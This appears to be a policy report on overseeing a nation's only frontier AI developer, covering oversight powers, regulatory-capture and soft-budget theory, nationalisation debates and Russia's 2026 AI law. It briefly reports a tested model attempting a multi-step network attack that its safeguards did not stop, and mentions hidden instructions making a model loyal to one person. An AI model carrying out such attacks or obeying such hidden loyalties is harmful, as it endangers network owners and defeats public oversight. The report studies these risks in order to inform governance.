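# Who oversees a nation's only frontier AI developer

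## What it means to have only one frontier AI developer, and what counts as oversight

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains general-purpose AI models (the kind behind chatbots and coding assistants) at or near the highest level of capability anyone has reached. The United States and China each have several. A few other countries have one, or one that the government treats as its own. In those countries, the government tends to have several ties to the company it is responsible for supervising. It may own shares in the company, buy from it, decide where it may sell, or tell it what its models may say.

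If that company releases an unsafe model, such as one that will help a stranger break into a hospital's network, who in the country can find out, and who can stop it?

Stopping a model depends a good deal on how the company released it. If the model runs on the company's own servers, the company can switch it off, or be ordered to by anyone with authority over it. The United States came close to giving such an order in June 2026, according to *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026). On 12 June the Commerce Department told the American developer Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person could use its two most advanced models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled both models for everybody, and international customers regained access to the more widely used one only on 1 July. If the model is open-weight, its developer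 has published the trained parameters for outsiders to download and run, and no order to the company can recall the copies.

### Frontier developers, sole developers and champions

Legislators have tried to define "frontier" with a numerical threshold. California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law on the safety of large models, covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including fine-tuning, according to the legislation tracker PolicyRisk. Under the law, a frontier developer is "large" if it has more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

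The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese company, trained its V4 Pro model of April 2026 with 9.7 × 10^24 operations, less than a tenth of the Californian threshold. A definition that excludes DeepSeek very likely excludes nearly every developer outside the two leading countries. For questions of oversight, it makes more sense to count a nation's most capable developer as a frontier AI developer even when it trails the world's leaders.

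A sole developer is the only company in a country that trains frontier models, or the only one that the state treats as its own. A national champion is a company that a government favours with money, contracts or rules because it wants the capability at home. Journalists use "champion" more loosely. Landauro and Howcroft (2026), for example, apply it to the Paris developer Mistral in *Mistral valorisé à environ €21 mds après une levée de fonds*, a report on its fundraising. The two labels often fit the same company, but a government can also favour one of several developers or give a sole developer no special support.

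### Why most countries have one candidate or none

The most expensive training run so far cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023, according to Poleg in *The price of the frontier*. A tenfold rise in a little over three years means the cost about doubled each year, slightly slower than the 2.4-fold yearly growth that Epoch AI had measured from 2016 onwards. In the same study, Epoch AI also estimated that hardware made up 47 to 67 per cent of the cost of developing a model, and research staff most of the rest.

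Developers spend less on the final training run, though, than on the work before it, which includes experiments, synthetic data and models that nobody outside the company ever sees. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent $5 billion on computing power for research and development in 2024, and that less than a tenth of it went on the runs behind its released models. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in the whole of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the €3 billion that Mistral raised that September as Europe's largest equity round for a technology company, yet the money would cover Anthropic's computing costs for about a month.

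Chips can also be hard to buy even with enough money. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes chip production as a binding constraint on new computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs data that, since 2022, 72 per cent of AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, leaving less than a fifth for all other countries.

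So why does a country have even one developer? Because following is much cheaper than leading. Denain and Wu put a year's research computing at $141 million for MiniMax and $216 million for Z.ai, two Chinese companies behind the frontier. A trailing company can read what the leaders publish, train on their models' outputs, or simply learn that something is possible. (Denain and Wu are careful here: a company that copies should spend a larger share of its budget on final runs, and MiniMax fits that pattern while Z.ai does not.)

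CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* tracks government-backed projects to build AI capacity at home. The ten biggest spenders account for roughly 90 per cent of disclosed investment, and other countries' totals rarely pass a few hundred million dollars. These totals mix announced plans with money already spent. A budget of that size might keep one developer like MiniMax supplied with computing power for a year or two. Splitting it between two rivals would risk leaving both too small, so a government has little reason to try. Most countries adapt a foreign open-weight model to their own language rather than build their own. As of June 2026, CNAS found 21 projects that train a model from scratch below the frontier.

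None of this makes a sole developer permanent. Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so "a determined state can always build last year's model". A second domestic company could do the same, but its model would still be behind the frontier developer's.

### Why a trailing developer still needs an overseer

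Most sole developers trail the leading American and Chinese companies, some by a long way. Every model that has topped Epoch AI's capability index since 2023 is American, and Chinese models have been seven months behind on average. Woodward and Rogoyski see no other state on a credible path to independent frontier capability. CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) places all government-backed models built from scratch far behind the frontier. Goldman writes in *Cohere's European push highlights the rise of AI's middle powers* (2026) that Canada's Cohere has struggled to keep pace.

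Oversight of such companies should not wait, since governments use their models precisely because they are domestic. The Swiss canton of Ticino adapted Apertus, a Swiss model well below the frontier, to translate confidential documents, and CNAS also lists a French defence AI programme. A fault in a model used this way affects sensitive files however the model ranks, and an official who accepts a weaker model for the sake of control may also be accepting more faults.

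Open release also matters because the best open-weight models lagged the best closed ones by only about four months in 2026, according to Epoch AI. In July, the British and American government testing institutes examined Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the model attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The strongest closed models, tested with their outer safeguards off, succeeded six or seven times in ten. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack.

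Kimi K3 is probably well ahead of any model a sole developer could publish today, so the test shows a danger that most sole developers' models don't yet pose. Because costs are falling, it seems unwise to assume that those models will take long to reach that point.

### The four powers of oversight

Oversight means the power to see what a developer does, judge it, and make it change or stop. It requires access to information, technical competence, authority to act, and independence from those who gain from the company's success. Three of these four requirements recur in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, which Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy wrote in July 2026 while the White House was reviewing a plan for an industry-funded standards body.

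An overseer first needs access, because without it the overseer can judge only what the company chooses to show. Nguyen and colleagues write that companies in the United States currently grant access at their own discretion, under non-disclosure agreements, one release at a time. They want guaranteed access instead, including to unreleased internal models.

People who can test advanced models are scarce everywhere, and they increasingly work for the companies that build them. This is a particular problem in a country with one developer, because that developer is the obvious employer for anyone with the skills to examine it. The science of testing is also unsettled. For example, a certificate issued for a model in March may mean little after an update in April.

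Authority can be blunt, as it was in the June 2026 order, for which the Commerce Department published no criteria and at first made no exceptions for allies. It can also be slight. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation under the Californian law, which is one five-hundredth of the revenue that makes a developer "large". According to an analysis for the California Assembly, legislators had also dropped a requirement for independent audits that would have begun in 2030, to address opponents' objections to the bill.

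Independence is the hardest requirement of oversight to meet when the state has a stake in the developer's success. An overseer is independent if its budget, appointments and decisions do not depend on the developer or on anyone who benefits from the developer's success. Nguyen and colleagues worry about companies paying for their own examination, as banks paid the agencies that rated their securities before the 2008 crisis, and they propose that only non-industry money should fund the writing of safety standards. But public money is not neutral if the government owns the developer or has told voters that the developer will secure the nation's independence, because the government then also gains from the developer's success. In that case, public funding removes the developer's financial influence but leaves the government's in place.

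Europe has a mild version of this overlap between regulator and investor. The European Commission's AI Office supervises providers of general-purpose models under the EU AI Act, and the Commission's Scaleup Europe Fund co-led Mistral's September round. An outside firm, EQT, manages the fund (Kitson 2026, *Mistral raises €3bn at a valuation of €21bn*), which puts some distance between the two roles.

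### Who might hold these powers

A ministry has authority, and the company usually listens to it, but it may also be the company's customer. A regulator with its own budget is more independent, provided it can hire people who understand the models. An AI safety institute (a government body that tests models) has such people but often cannot order the company to do anything. Courts can compel documents and halt a product, but only after somebody brings a case. Parliaments can summon executives and change the law. Shareholders can replace the management, and a state that holds the shares can do so without passing a law.

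Outside overseers are bodies outside the national government, such as the EU AI Office, a foreign testing institute or a research group. The institutes that examined Kimi K3 published their findings a week after its launch and had no authority over Moonshot. Journalists also lack authority, and they have less technical help. Employees know the most about the developer's work but have less power than any other overseer to direct it, so their oversight depends heavily on whether they can speak safely. The Californian law bars retaliation against staff who report catastrophic risks.

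### The state's levers

Governments reach a developer through four levers, any of which can serve safety or something else.

- Ownership lets the state appoint directors, supply capital and replace managers.
- A licence is any state permission or official status that a developer needs to release, export or sell a model, and the state can refuse or withdraw it.
- Purchase gives the state a customer's influence, which shrinks as its offices come to depend on the product.
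- A content demand is a requirement, formal or informal, about what a model must or must not say.

The content demand raises the question of whom the model should serve, which safety testing alone does not settle. In *Sovereign AI*, Singh and Sengupta (2025) ask whose values a national model contains and with how much democratic legitimacy. Government alignment means that a model's behaviour follows the wishes of those in office. Public alignment means that it follows the interests of the people it affects. Often both require the same behaviour, such as refusing to help a poisoner. They differ when, say, a patient asks about a remedy that officials promote but the evidence does not support. A model that repeats the official line is aligned with the government but fails the patient. Goldman reports that users outside China have raised similar concerns about how Chinese open-weight models handle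 history, politics and even medicine.

### The countries compared

Singh and Sengupta place the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia at the state-led end of a range and the United States near the market-led end. The last column below lists bodies with some formal claim to supervise, whether or not they have used it.

| Country | Developer | Owner | Domestic rivals | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
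| Russia | Sberbank | State majority | Yandex | Central bank, for its banking business |
| United Arab Emirates | G42; Technology Innovation Institute | Abu Dhabi state investors, Microsoft and others (G42); Abu Dhabi government (the institute) | Each other | Federal and Abu Dhabi authorities |
| Saudi Arabia | HUMAIN | State, chiefly through its Public Investment Fund | None of similar size | Saudi Data and AI Authority |
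| France | Mistral | Founders and investors, including ASML, Samsung and the Scaleup Europe Fund | None of similar size | EU AI Office |
| Canada | Cohere | Private investors | None of similar size | Federal government, with advice from the Canadian AI Safety Institute |
| China | Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and others | Mostly private or listed companies | Several | Cyberspace Administration of China and other ministries |
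| United States | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI | Private or listed companies | Several | Commerce Department, for exports; California's Attorney General, under state law |

Russia and the Emirates do not strictly have a sole developer, since Sberbank competes with Yandex and the Emirates have two organisations that train models. Both countries are grouped with Saudi Arabia because of state ownership. A Russian official who wanted to discipline Sberbank would be acting against a company in which the state holds the majority. If Abu Dhabi switched from one developer to the other, the government would still be supervising an organisation it had funded.

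## Theory: supervising a firm the state cannot replace

If a government halts its only frontier AI developer, government offices have to switch to a foreign model or go without one, and the government may lose money and prestige it has put into the company. Grounding one airline out of ten is less disruptive because most passengers can fly with another. Economists studied governments' dependence on firms they cannot easily replace long before AI companies existed, in transport, state factories and weapons plants. Four of their arguments are relevant to a sole developer: regulatory capture, the soft budget constraint, mutual dependence between one buyer and one seller, and the conflict between owning a company and regulating it.

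### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture means that an agency serves the industry it is supposed to control. Political scientists had described such agencies by the 1960s, and Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) gave economists a reason to expect them. The state has powers to tax, forbid and compel that no company has, so Stigler treats regulation as a product that industries try to buy with political support.

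Stigler argues that an industry would usually rather have a barrier against newcomers than money from the state, because newcomers would share the money. His example is the American quota on oil imports, which cost consumers about $5 billion a year. The industry would have gained as much from $2.5 billion in cash, but refiners would have had to split the cash with anyone who opened a refinery.

Industries also want rules against substitutes. When trucks began to compete with railways, Texas and Louisiana limited trucks that served two or more railway stations to loads of 7,000 pounds, but allowed 14,000 pounds for trucks that served only one station and so did not compete with the railway.

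The public tolerates such rules because they cost each person little. A refiner with millions at stake will study an import quota closely, while a driver who pays slightly more for petrol has no reason to find out why.

A sole developer is in a better position than Stigler's oil refiners. An industry with many firms has to organise itself and divide the gains, and politicians tend to favour the small firms. The smallest refiners received import quotas equal to 11.4 per cent of their daily oil use, while the largest received 3.8 per cent. A sole developer has no other firms to organise or share with, so a cash subsidy suits it as well as a barrier against competitors does. Its substitutes are foreign models, and a rule that keeps them out of government offices would protect it much as load limits on trucks protected the railways.

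Safety rules can also shield an established firm from competition without anyone intending it. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) summarises the economist Sam Peltzman's later view that large drug companies can bear the cost of proving a medicine safe far more easily than small ones can. Similarly, a demanding licence for AI models might be good policy and still ensure that no competitor to the sole developer emerges.

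Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, think Stigler exaggerated industry's influence over regulation. Within a few years of his article, the United States deregulated airlines and trucking, and it was also adopting environmental rules that industry had opposed. His evidence was also thin. He found that states with longer railway hauls allowed heavier trucks, and he took this as a sign of railway influence, since trucks competed less with railways over long distances. But states with longer hauls may simply be more thinly populated, so that heavy trucks endanger fewer people there.

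Peltzman's 1976 version of the theory is more moderate. His regulator gives something to every group that can offer political support, so the result depends on who opposes the company. In most industries, that includes its competitors. A sole developer's customers or critics may complain, but there is no domestic competitor with the engineers to show that they are right.

### The soft budget constraint

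The economist János Kornai described a problem that, unlike capture, can arise without lobbying. A company with a hard budget constraint has to close if it keeps spending more than it earns. The constraint softens when somebody else, usually the state, covers the difference through subsidies, tax exemptions or easy credit. In *The Soft Budget Constraint*, Kornai (1986) argues that the constraint becomes softer as a rescue seems more likely.

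Before anything goes wrong, a government wants to sound strict so that managers take care. After a failure, strictness can no longer change how careful they were, and a rescue often looks cheaper than a closure. Managers can foresee this, so they discount the threat of closure from the start.

Guriev (2017), in *Soft budget constraints and state capitalism*, adds a supervising official, and his model runs in four steps.

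1. A politician promises the official a bonus if a state-owned company does well and nothing if it fails. The official studies the company and approves its investment.
2. The investment succeeds or fails, depending partly on how hard the company's managers work.
3. The official sees the result. If the investment failed, the public would be better off closing or selling the company. But then the official would certainly lose the bonus, so the official puts in more money and hopes for a recovery.
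4. The politician sees only the final result and pays accordingly. The managers, who expected the extra money, made less effort in step 2.

Nobody in the model is corrupt, and the politician wants what is best for the public. The outcome holds only for some values of the bonus, the effort and the quality of the company.

Kornai and Guriev were writing about money, but their argument largely applies to safety too. Suppose an official has certified a model and a later test shows that it helps users attack computer networks. Withdrawing the certificate would raise the question of why the official issued it. The official can postpone that question by asking the developer for a patch and hoping it works. Fines have a similar weakness, because taxpayers end up paying a large fine if the state then tops up the company's capital.

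But a government can rescue a company without protecting its managers or shareholders. Guriev notes that in the bailouts after the 2008 financial crisis, chief executives lost their jobs and shareholders took heavy losses. A threat to dismiss a sole developer's managers may therefore be credible even if a threat to close the developer is not. A threat to impose losses on shareholders is weaker when the state is one of them. Guriev proposes more transparency, better corporate governance and a legal ban on preferential rescues, like the European Union's rules on state aid. He expects officials to look for ways around such a ban but thinks a strict one would still make rescues rarer.

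### Mutual dependence between one buyer and one seller

A market with a single buyer and a single seller is a bilateral monopoly. Defence is the usual example. According to *Market Power*, a set of University of Warwick lecture notes, the ministry wants the best combination of quantity and quality for its money, and the contractor wants the money for the least effort. The contractor's factories have few other uses and the ministry has few other suppliers, so neither side can easily leave.

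This creates what economists call a hold-up problem, in which one side can worsen the terms once the other has committed itself. Harrison and Markevich (2007) examined an extreme case in *Quantity Versus Quality in the Soviet Market for Weapons*. Soviet arms factories knew the defence ministry could not buy elsewhere, and they typically exploited this by delivering poor quality. The ministry responded by placing its own agents in industry.

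The state owned the weapons factories, the buyer was a state agency, and both answered to Stalin, but this common ownership did not remove the hold-up problem. According to *Contracting for Quality under a Dictator*, a chapter on the same market from 1930 to 1950, the eventual compromise restored quality but reduced quantity, and it had to be hidden from Stalin because it was illicit. Common ownership therefore did not guarantee that he knew what the factories and the buyer were doing.

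Safety is the aspect of an AI model's quality that a buyer can least easily check. A ministry notices at once if a translation tool is slow but may not notice for years that it leaks documents under an unusual prompt, so a developer under pressure to deliver has an incentive to save effort on safety. Resident inspectors are an obvious response, provided they understand the product and report to someone other than the office that needs it delivered.

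The state also has leverage over the developer, because it can withdraw a contract, a licence or a supply of computing power. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that once a model becomes strategically indispensable, the state is likely to oppose the developer's limits on its use more firmly. A government might therefore use its leverage to get fewer safeguards.

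The comparison with weapons has limits. An AI developer can usually sell to private companies, which an arms maker often cannot, and a ministry can sometimes buy a foreign model. Releasing a model openly also reduces the developer's leverage over the ministry, which can keep running the last published version whatever happens to the company.

### Owner and regulator at once

Kalash (2026) argues in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* that a state owning part of an AI company may be slower to investigate it, hold it liable for harm or act against its market power. Kalash doubts that a government can credibly be shareholder, customer, regulator and competition authority without firm barriers between those roles.

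Kalash would let the state hold shares through a public fund kept separate from any ministry that regulates, buys or uses AI, and would cap or suspend the fund's voting rights. The state would have no special power over what models produce and would not promise to rescue the company automatically. It could require the company to deposit its safety documentation with a third party, so that essential knowledge survives if the company fails.

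A fund of this kind would help with the financial conflict but much less with the one in Guriev's model. The official in that model owns no shares and protects the company because its failure would expose his own. A minister who has promised voters a national AI model is in much the same position. Without a vote or a board seat, the state would also lose inside knowledge of the company, which is one of the better reasons to own shares.

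### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that a sole developer's model has a 5 per cent chance of causing harm of 1,000, in whatever unit the government uses to compare losses. The expected harm is 0.05 × 1,000 = 50. If the state halted the model, it would suffer a loss of 100 from disrupted services, lost capability and political embarrassment. Since that loss is larger than the expected harm, the government leaves the model running.

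Now suppose that a domestic rival could replace 80 per cent of what the state would lose from a halt. The loss falls to 20, and the government halts the model. Finally, suppose that the state also owns 25 per cent of the developer, that the whole company is worth 200, and that a halt would make its shares worthless. The state would lose another 50, for a total of 70, and the government again does not halt the model.

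The government halts when the probability of harm multiplied by its size exceeds the loss from halting. With the size of the harm fixed at 1,000, the probability at which the government halts depends on the situation.

| Situation | Cost of a halt to whoever decides | Decision at 5% risk | Risk above which it halts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sole developer, no state shares | 100 | Does not halt | 10% |
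| Rival replaces 80% of the loss | 20 | Halts | 2% |
| Rival, and state owns 25% | 70 | Does not halt | 7% |
| Outside overseer who ignores the cost | 0 | Halts | Any risk above zero |

The last column also matters to the developer. If it took care only to avoid a halt, it would reduce the risk to just under 2 per cent when it had a rival, and to just under 10 per cent when it had none. Real companies have other reasons to take care, such as lawsuits and the consciences of their staff. The government's decision also depends on the size of the state's stake. With a rival in place, a 5 per cent stake would raise the cost of a halt from 20 to 30, and the government would still act. Its decision would change only if the stake exceeded 15 per cent.

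Unlike the other costs, the state's loss on its shares is partly somebody else's gain. If customers move to the rival, much of the developer's value moves with them, so the country as a whole loses less than the state's accounts show. In the third row, the government keeps a dangerous model running partly to avoid this loss.

An outside overseer has no shares in the company and no offices that rely on it. Some outsiders may also count harm that a national government leaves out, such as damage to people in other countries. But if the country loses 100 when the sole developer's model is halted, an overseer who ignores that loss will still halt the model at a 5 per cent risk, to avoid an expected harm of 50. It would do the same at a risk of 0.1 per cent. This is a serious mistake if the loss consists of hospital systems that stop working.

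The public may not bear the full loss of 100 from a halt. If 60 of it is embarrassment for ministers, the public would lose only 40, and the outside overseer was right to order the halt. The government knows best what the 100 contains, but it also has the strongest reason to overstate it. An outsider may have its own interests too, particularly a foreign government with a competing company to promote. One reasonable arrangement would let outsiders test the model and publish their findings, while the national government keeps the decision but has to give its reasons in public.

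The example leaves out partial measures. Suppose the developer could halve the risk by switching off one feature, and the state would lose 10 as a result. The expected harm would fall by 25, so even a government that depends on the developer would order the change. Dependence mostly weakens supervision when the remedy would impose a large loss on the state, and an overseer needs such remedies when a milder one has failed.

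### The case for state ownership

So far ownership has appeared only as a reason not to act. Defenders of ownership also have good arguments, and the same invented numbers help explain one of them.

Shareholders in a limited company can lose no more than they invested. If the developer is worth 200 and its model causes harm of 1,000, they lose at most 200 and other people bear the rest. A 5 per cent risk of that harm therefore costs shareholders an expected 10, and left to themselves they would refuse to pay 30 for a safeguard that removed it. A state that owned the whole company would still have to repair damaged hospitals and absorb lost tax revenue. Its expected loss would be closer to the full 50, so the safeguard would be worth buying. Compulsory insurance could give private owners a similar incentive, but only if an insurer were willing to cover such a risk.

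An owner can also get information from inside the company. An outside regulator may have to ask for test results, but a state with directors on the board could see a bad result before the model is released, when the problem is easy to fix. The state might then never have to choose between halting the model and leaving it alone.

A state can also choose to earn less. Private investors expect a return, and a manager who delays a release by six months has to justify it to them. A government can accept the delay because it thinks the public will be safer. Voters can remove a government that chose badly, but not the board of a private company. If the country has only one project, no domestic competitor could release first.

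A state owner may therefore be better at preventing a dangerous release but worse at withdrawing one. Which effect is larger depends on how often the early checks fail.

### The dispute over public ownership

In May 2026 Taimur Baig, chief economist of the Singaporean bank DBS, and Anthony Annett, formerly of the International Monetary Fund, argued for nationalising parts of the AI industry. *Who should own AI?* (Khanna, 2026) sets out their case before rejecting it. Baig and Annett compare AI with nuclear technology, which states keep under control because it can supply power or destroy cities. They worry that the few companies building the most capable models will turn economic power into political power. They also think the public deserves a share of the profits because it paid for much of the early research and produced the data. In *Kopi Time E178*, a DBS Economics & Strategy podcast,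 they draw on the twentieth century's experience of publicly owned strategic assets to answer critics who say that nationalisation comes too late or would harm innovation.

Khanna's main objection is that nobody can fence off AI the way a state fences off a reactor. Uranium is a physical substance, whereas models and know-how have already spread to universities and private laptops. He concedes that the nuclear comparison works best for frontier models, and that nationalising their developers may make AI safer. But he expects nationalisation to make AI slower and less capable too, and would prefer the state to act as a referee.

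The concession matters here because the question is who can keep a developer safe. Slowness is still a drawback. Discussing China, the Cairo Review warns that a nationalised company could lose its best researchers and fall behind even with privileged access to state computing power. Officials might then turn to a better foreign model, over which they have less control.

Adam Thierer opposes even small state shareholdings. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he calls outright ownership "hard" nationalisation and equity stakes or profit-sharing deals "soft". He argues that both replace competition with political choice, since officials would have to decide which companies and technical approaches deserve support. He also sees dangers for free speech, and would rather deal with AI's risks through broad taxes and rules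 that apply to everyone.

The part of this argument about competition is weaker when there is only one developer, because there is little domestic competition to damage, though state ownership could still discourage a second company from starting. The worry about speech is stronger, because a government that owned the only national model would have more say over its answers, and people would have no other domestic model to turn to for different ones.

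Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, want public ownership only if the companies fail financially. Congress would then oversee their research as it oversees national laboratories, and public bodies would run the data centres like water or electricity utilities. Training would serve the public rather than investors, with less duplicated effort. Yet Blueprint for Free Speech's *How public good can trump private profit* counts Schneier and Sanders among the sceptics of public stakes in AI companies, and reports that they prefer regulation like that for airlines and drug makers. The two positions are compatible because a minority stake gives the state a reason to want profits, while a full takeover could remove profit as the aim.

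A takeover would not harden the budget constraint, however. Schneier and Sanders describe the companies as "too valuable to let die", and Kornai thought managers would learn to rely on that belief. If the managers of a public laboratory know that the state will always keep it open, they need some other reason to fear a bad safety report.

### One national project or several

A separate debate concerns how many projects a country should have, regardless of who owns them. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares a single Western effort with several competing ones. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across all kinds of intellectual work. A sole developer that trails the frontier is much less powerful than the project Forethought describes, but some of the reasoning applies to both.

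Merging the projects would reduce the pressure to release before a domestic competitor. Forethought thinks the benefit may be smaller than it looks, because regulation could also slow a domestic race and because competitors sometimes improve one another's safety by examining each other's systems and publishing safety research to look more responsible. The foreign race would continue, and might speed up if China responded by centralising its own work. A sole developer that trails its foreign rivals already faces pressure to catch up with them, even without a domestic competitor.

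Forethought weighs this gain against a greater concentration of power. With one project, fewer people outside it would have the skill and the motive to expose wrongdoing, such as a hidden instruction that makes a model loyal to a particular person. The project and the government would also become less independent of each other, since a president can be involved much more closely with one company than with five. A government could add checks by law, for instance by letting private companies adapt and sell the project's models. But a later government could repeal those checks, whereas competitors check one another because their survival depends on it.

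Forethought tentatively concludes that one project would probably be worse, and stresses how uncertain this is. It also thinks that how well a project is designed matters more than how many projects there are. The second conclusion is more useful for a country that can afford only one developer.

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) asks how to make a project run by the American government safer, without taking a side on whether to centralise. Technical teams would report dangerous capabilities at fixed intervals, after each set increase in computing power, and whenever a model showed an ability on an agreed list. Reporting would start well below the level of danger that requires a pause. Either technical staff or the leadership could trigger an emergency pause, and a dissenting employee could stay anonymous by acting through a representative.

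Her most important proposal is that Congress give a board of technical experts binding authority over the training of new models. At set checkpoints, the project would have to show that continuing was safe. This changes the calculation in the worked example because work would stop by default until the board approved the next stage, so nobody would have to order a halt. The 100 would still give the board a reason to continue, but its members would have to approve that decision in their own names.

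### Where the two sides part

Most of these writers accept that private developers can be dangerous and that governments should respond. They differ over whether anyone checks the government. Schneier and Sanders rely on Congress and on democratic control. Thierer expects officials to use whatever power they get, and Forethought asks what would stop a very powerful project from ignoring its limits.

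The case for state ownership depends heavily on whether others can hold the government to account. A state owner can see inside the company, but the public benefits only if courts, legislators or journalists can learn what it saw. A government has more to lose from harm to its citizens when they can vote it out. It can also forgo profit, but this helps safety only if it does not pursue prestige or military advantage instead. The absence of a domestic race reduces the pressure to hurry whether or not the country is democratic, but it helps less if the government sets its own deadline. State ownership of the sole developer might therefore improve oversight in a country with independent courts and a strong parliament. Where one group controls the ministry, the courts and the company, ownership gives that group more power without adding a check on it.

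### What the theory predicts

If these arguments are right, we should expect governments to tolerate more risk from a sole developer than from one of several, and more still when they own a large share of it. They would prefer patches, warnings and changes of management to withdrawing a model. Safety work that buyers cannot easily observe would decline first. Governments would become stricter when a good foreign or open-weight substitute appears, even if the developer's behaviour stays the same.

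In the worked example, the decision changes with the size of the stake and the quality of the substitute. The theory cannot determine how large these effects are for a real AI developer, and nobody has measured them. It also cannot determine whether a state owner's better view of the company outweighs its reluctance to act on what it sees.

Leniency does not prove capture either, for the same reason that heavy trucks did not prove the influence of the railways. A government that leaves a risky model running may be protecting its friends, or it may have compared 50 with 100 and decided correctly. An outsider would need to see the government's risk estimate and which losses from a halt it counted to tell the difference.

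## Case reports: state-owned developers in Russia, the UAE and Saudi Arabia

In Russia, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, the state controls or largely funds the most capable AI developers. If state ownership weakens supervision, the effect should be easiest to see in these countries. The evidence consists mostly of laws, company announcements and press reports. These can show who holds a power, such as who chairs a company's board or which ministry grants a licence, but usually not how the holder uses it in private. If a minister phoned a chief executive to ask for different answers about a war, the public would probably learn of it only if an employee felt safe enough to report it.

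### Sberbank and its owner

Sberbank (Sber) is Russia's largest bank and the developer of the GigaChat models. The central bank held a controlling stake of just over half the shares until 2020, when the government bought it with money from the National Wealth Fund, a state reserve of oil revenue. The sale separated ownership of the bank from supervision of its banking business, which is the central bank's job. Ownership and regulation of its AI models are not separate, because the government holds the shares and also regulates AI through one of its ministries.

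A majority shareholder can normally decide who runs a company. Sberbank's chief executive, German Gref, was Russia's economy minister before he joined the bank. The state also matters as a customer. *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race* (Kiselev, 2026) describes GigaChat as a niche product for the domestic market, particularly the state sector.

### Federal Law 243-FZ

Russia adopted its first law devoted to AI, Federal Law 243-FZ, on 26 July 2026. It applies to "large foundation models", meaning general-purpose models with at least one billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The threshold is low, as businesses already use models with three billion parameters or more, according to the law firm Denuo's commentary, *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

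A developer can apply for one of two kinds of official status. A "sovereign" model is one that a Russian company has developed at every stage and could fully reproduce, including the training. A "national" model may contain foreign components if they have open-source licences and a Russian company controls the model's essential characteristics. Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026) lists the requirements that apply to both:

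- The Russian state, a regional or local authority, or a Russian citizen with no other nationality must control more than half of the votes in the developer.
- The developer must process requests and store data in Russian-owned data centres inside Russia.
- The model must comply with Russian law and with "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values".

Either status requires developers to meet a content requirement, take security measures, write technical documentation, and set rules for operating the model, including how to update it and take it out of service. In return, developers get state support and may train on lawfully obtained or freely accessible copyrighted works without the owners' permission.

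These duties apply only to developers of sovereign and national models, so a company that does not want the status can release a model to the public without taking them on. Even for companies that want it, the authorities have not yet introduced specific penalties, according to SL Legal's *Russia adopted its first AI law* (2026). The same commentary reports that, under a draft government resolution, the Ministry of Digital Development will become the main regulator. The ministry will therefore have more say over which models the state promotes than over which ones a company must withdraw.

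The law's most valuable benefit may be a protected market. The government can decide where organisations may use only sovereign or national models, according to Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026). The digital minister, Maksut Shadaev, named four areas in November: education, healthcare, public administration and critical information infrastructure, such as the computer systems of power companies. Officials and companies still disagree about how strict the rule should be, according to Antipov's *Российский ИИ по обязанности. Минцифры назвало четыре сферы, где хочет ужесточить правила* (2026). Some want to allow only sovereign models, while others want to keep the right to install and adapt free foreign ones.

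Large companies told the ministry that free open models sometimes outperform Russian ones. Shadaev, the minister, accepts this but argues that Russian developers need demand and income to improve. Stigler thought industries would seek rules against substitutes, and Shadaev openly defends such a rule as a source of revenue for the industry.

As a safeguard, the ministry proposes letting an organisation that uses a sovereign model run an open foreign model beside it on the same tasks, so that everyone can see which does better. If the government keeps this exception, it would partly make up for the lack of domestic competitors, because a hospital could show that the approved model gives worse answers, which it could not do if foreign models were banned.

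The law's general provisions began to apply on 1 September 2026, and its rules on sovereign and national models begin on 1 March 2027. If the government reserves a sector, models already in use there on 1 March 2027 may stay until 1 September 2032, provided the data stay in Russia. A hospital that prefers a foreign open-weight model therefore has a good reason to install one before March 2027.

The government defends the law on grounds of independence and safety. Its explanatory note, as summarised by Interfax, lists faster development, technological independence, protection of people and the state, and more efficient administration. Dmitry Grigorenko, then the deputy prime minister in charge of digital policy, said it was important "to give Russian AI its own color" to encourage its use in critical fields. The safety argument has some force, since a ministry takes an obvious risk when it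 sends confidential files to a foreign company's servers. But the location of the servers does not determine whether a model gives patients correct advice.

### Who will test the Russian models

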